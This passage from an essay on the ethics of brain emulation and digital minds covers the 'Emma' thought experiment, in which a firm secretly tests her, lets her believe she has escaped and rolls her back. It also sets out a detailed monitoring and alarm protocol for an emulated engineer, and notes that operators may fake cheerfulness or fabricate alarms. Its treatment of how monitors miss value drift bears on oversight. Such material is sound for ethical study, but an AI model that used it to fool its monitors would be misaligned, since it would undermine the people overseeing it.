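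The firm then checks that her goals are safe. It lets her believe she has escaped, watches what she does, erases her memory and adjusts her brain if it dislikes the result. It also rolls her back to a rested state instead of letting her sleep. This stage lasts about ten million years for her but just under two years in the outside world, so she runs roughly five million times faster than real time.

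An emulation of one person should start much closer to a working mind than Emma did. But a builder who tuned a flawed model by trial and error, with the person awake, could put that person through a shorter version of her early life. Even a millionth of her several million years of psychosis would last several years, which is a strong reason to do as much of the tuning as possible under simulated anaesthesia.

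Bradley and Saad argue that the firm wrongs Emma in ten ways: creation, destruction, suffering, deception, brainwashing, surveillance, exploitation, confinement, stunting her abilities and denying her any political voice. They add that the firm would have to show it had not missed any others, including harms that no human could undergo or imagine. A careful operator might do several of these things to prevent drift.

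| Safeguard | Wrong it can commit | A less harmful version |
|---|---|---|
| Secret tests of honesty | Deception | The person agrees beforehand that some tests will come unannounced |
| Recording everything | Surveillance | Record a few agreed measurements |
| Rollback after a change in values | Destruction | End the person's job and leave the person alone |
| Adjusting the brain until the old values return | Brainwashing | Argue with the person, who may not be persuaded |
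| Cutting off outside contact for security | Confinement | Filter files but let messages through |

The firm might reply that Emma's life is good overall. Bradley and Saad answer with an example from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, that having once supported a colleague's pay rise doesn't entitle you to punch her. The firm might also say that a less scrupulous competitor would have treated Emma worse. Bradley and Saad answer that if every firm used this excuse, the firms would together create the competitive pressure they cite. They consider it reasonable to put the probability that Emma is conscious at 50% or more, but say that 1% would be enough to require a justification.

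Consent is a more promising defence of monitoring for a human emulation than for Emma. She couldn't consent to the process that made her able to consent, and by the time she was able, the firm had already shaped her values. A human volunteer can agree to monitoring before anyone has had a chance to alter them. The emulation still has to confirm that consent after waking, because it is easier to agree to constant monitoring before experiencing it.

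Bradley and Saad's most drastic remedy is a global moratorium on more advanced AI and emulations until there is a plan for both safety and fair treatment. They concede that this may be unrealistic, and suggest four lesser measures:

- bans on particular designs, such as those with signs of consciousness
- money for research on safety and on which systems have interests of their own
- a tax that rises with both the signs of moral status and the severity of the treatment
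- legal protection

A ban would prevent another case like Emma's, but it would also stop a dying volunteer whose only hope of survival is emulation. The tax is more flexible, but enforcing it would require measuring mistreatment inside a private computer.

The Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research held a workshop on brain emulation in Stockholm on 28 and 29 January 2025, and speakers have since posted individual work. *From Structure to Self* (Koene, 2025) treats philosophy of mind as the key to emulation. Another speaker's slides, *Reexamining the neurobiological correlates of subjective experience for whole-brain emulation* (Lifeboat Foundation, 2025), suggest that biological processes other than ordinary nerve signals may affect experience over periods from milliseconds to years. If that is right, an emulation could pass every test in its first month and still lack a process that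 affects experience only over years.

### Why good intentions are not enough

*Can software suffer?* (2014) reports that Sandberg called on modellers to guard against software suffering. Chomanski thinks the outcome depends less on the modellers' character than on the institutions around them. He imagines a genie who offers a man called Balthasar the chance to turn a frozen embryo into a child with a brain device that lets Balthasar alone change its personality or kill it. Balthasar could accept if everyone always did what justice requires, but accepting would be monstrous in a world of sadists. In the real world, whether he may accept depends on what stops him, and others, from abusing the device.

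Regulators are imperfect too, and Chomanski fears that political interests would capture a licensing system for builders. He cites studies that found mandatory reporting and child protection investigations had no effect on children's well-being, and says there is little solid evidence that research ethics boards protect the people in experiments. He raises the same doubt about Sandberg's proposal to give emulated people strict privacy and legal ownership or protection of the hardware they run on, because someone would have to enforce it.

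He would rather rely on competition. Emulated people could earn money and pay protection agencies, which would have a financial reason to look after them and to find anyone whose current protector was failing them. Someone planning to be emulated could sign up with an agency before the scan. Emulated people might also choose their citizenship.

This offers the least protection to the most vulnerable emulations. A healthy emulated lawyer could shop for an agency, but someone in a state like Emma's couldn't. An operator could also stop an unhappy customer from complaining by restoring her from an earlier backup. Chomanski himself worries that jurisdictions might compete for business by weakening their definition of abuse. For emulated animals, which can't sign contracts, he suggests letting outsiders sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages. The same rule could protect failed versions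 of human emulations.

All of this assumes that the law recognises the emulated person as able to own property, sign contracts and sue. Sandberg lists questions that copying would raise: whether a contract or a marriage binds every copy, whether every copy is responsible for what the original did, how to stop people from copying themselves to win elections, and whether inactive backups own anything. McKenzie and colleagues note that being run on a system controlled by someone who doesn't care about your interests is more worrying if you believe the emulation would be you. Volunteers could reduce this risk before the scan, perhaps by leaving the computer and the money for running it to trustees who have no stake in the work.

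### One subjective year at 100×

Suppose an emulated engineer called Ruth has passed the tests for a new emulation and agrees to work for one subjective year at 100× speed. The year takes 87.6 hours in the outside world, or about 3.7 days, and each of her days takes 14.4 minutes.

She can't spend the year alone. Two hours a day of live conversation with biological people would take 730 outside hours, eight times as long as the rest of the year. So she lives with housemates who run at the same speed, and the software changes the speed of the whole house at once so that she doesn't lose their company when she slows down for a call. Once a month she talks for an hour with an old friend and an hour with an independent reviewer, both at normal speed. These calls add 24 outside hours, so the year takes about 4.7 outside days and the reviewers need 14 eight-hour shifts.

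Staff first set off every alarm, with Ruth's knowledge, to check that the house slows down and the reviewer's phone rings. Ruth tests her own controls. The house then runs for one subjective day at 10×, which takes 2.4 hours, and for one subjective week at 100×, which takes 1 hour 41 minutes. The reviewer talks to Ruth before the year begins.

| Interval for Ruth | Outside interval | Check | Response to a bad result |
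|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | None | Seizures, faults in the virtual body or world | Pause at once |
| Continuous | None | More than 30 hours awake | Slow to normal speed |
| Daily | 14.4 minutes | Hours slept, movement, reaction time, time with housemates, delay in answering calls | Slow to normal speed and call the reviewer |
| Weekly | 1 hour 41 minutes | Short questions about mood and unreality | The same |
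| Monthly | 7.3 hours | Interview and a test of motivation | Reviewer decides |
| Every three months | 21.9 hours | The full baseline tests | Reviewer decides |

If an alarm goes off whenever any of the five daily measures is at least two standard deviations worse than usual for Ruth, it will go off by chance about 42 times a year, assuming her daily scores vary independently and follow a normal curve. If the software waits for two bad days in a row on the same measure, there will be about one such alarm a year, or somewhat more in practice, because bad days tend to cluster.

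The stricter rule reacts more slowly. If Ruth really gets worse by two standard deviations on one measure, the alarm takes an average of six of her days to go off. If she gets worse by one standard deviation, it takes 46. Lack of sleep needs a faster response, so it has its own limit of 30 of her hours, or 18 outside minutes.

The house slows down after an alarm. The reviewer may take 20 minutes to reach a screen, which would be 33 hours for Ruth at the earlier speed. If nobody answers within half an hour, the software pauses the house.

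Ruth can slow down, pause or call the reviewer at any time without giving a reason, and staff can't disable these controls. The futurist George Dvorsky proposed a list of rights for human-like emulations, including the right not to be shut down against their will, and later wanted to add Sandberg's idea of a right to live in real time, according to Gizmodo. Ruth also needs a right to be resumed, since a paused person can't ask for anything. When she pauses, she chooses a date or an event that will wake her. If she chooses neither, the reviewer wakes her after one outside day to ask what she wants.

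### A false alarm and a missed case

In her second month, Ruth's reactions are slow two mornings running. This triggers an alarm, and the house slows down. The reviewer finds that she and her housemates have been staying up late to rehearse a play. Twenty-five minutes later, they return to full speed. The delay hardly matters, but Ruth is annoyed, and she may start hiding her late nights if each one leads to an interview. The reviewer shows her what triggered the alarm and lets her mark a few late nights in advance. The number has to be limited because someone becoming manic would also plan to stay up.

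In the missed case, which begins in the spring, Ruth sleeps well, likes her housemates and gradually stops caring about people outside. None of the daily alarms goes off, because everything they measure stays normal. On one of the value scales in the baseline tests, her true score falls by 0.4 standard deviations every three months, or 1.6 over the year. A single score on such a scale has to move by 1.66 to count as a change, so comparing one test at the start with one at the end has slightly less than an even chance of detecting the decline.

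If Ruth took the test on three days at the start and three at the end, the chance of detecting a change would rise to about 90%, assuming the errors are independent. Testing her with realistic choices about other people's money or safety would also help. Once staff find the change, Ruth has to leave any job that depends on her concern for outsiders, so the money that keeps her running must not depend on that job.

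### When interests conflict

**Privacy and monitoring.** Ruth's brain activity could reveal far more than her sleep times. The software can reduce the raw data to the few numbers in the table and show staff only those. The reviewer can open the rest after an alarm, and Ruth can see who has looked. Sandberg suggested encrypted emulations and tamper-resistant hardware, which would also make it harder for a thief to copy her. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) tentatively favour publishing emulation software if the computers can be kept secure. If they can't, publishing it may make things worse.

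Staff will miss some trouble if they monitor less, but more monitoring wouldn't catch everything either. Bradley and Saad point out that the brain signs of pain in humans may be a poor guide to pain in an emulation whose activity lies outside the human range. The reviewer should therefore also ask Ruth each month whether anything is wrong that nobody has asked about.

**Treatment and rollback.** Suppose Ruth starts having panic attacks in her ninth month. Twenty weekly sessions with a biological therapist would take a little over two outside days, with the sessions run at normal speed and the weeks between them at 100×. A rollback to the eighth month would take minutes, so an operator with a deadline will prefer it. But she would lose the month, and the panic may return if its cause remains. Staff should look for the cause and offer treatment first. They should roll her back only if she asks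 for it while well enough to decide, or if she left instructions that cover the case. If they do, they should keep the later state.

**Ruth and the operator disagree.** If Ruth wants to stop, she stops. She may lose her fee, but not her home. If the operator wants to stop and she doesn't, the operator can pause the house for one outside day, after which it resumes unless the reviewer agrees there is a danger. The hardest case is when Ruth insists she is well but the reviewer thinks she is losing touch with reality, since people who are short of sleep often can't tell that they are impaired. *Creating Ethical Beings Ethically*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, proposes that a committee consent on behalf of a being that can't, provided its members put that being's interests ahead of the experiment. That condition excludes the operator's staff. Ruth could name the members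 herself before the scan, which partly answers Chomanski's doubts about ethics boards.

An operator may profit from ignoring distress. Bradley and Saad observe that a company has a reason to prevent the *appearance* of suffering, because that is cheaper than preventing the suffering itself. It may train emulated people to sound cheerful or quietly raise the alarm thresholds. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, expect economic pressure to lead operators to erase "obsolete" minds and give their hardware to more productive ones, so a mind that needs months of treatment will look like a bad investment.

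False alarms help show whether a company is following the rules. Under Ruth's rules, ten people who each work for a year should set off about nine by chance. A company that followed the rules would report none less than once in 10,000 times, so a report of none is very strong evidence that it didn't. An inspector, or a tax office applying Bradley and Saad's tax, could check this without reading anyone's thoughts. A company might invent a few alarms to look honest, so the signals should go straight to the reviewer, and the inspector should sometimes ask a volunteer to stay up all night and see whether the phone rings.
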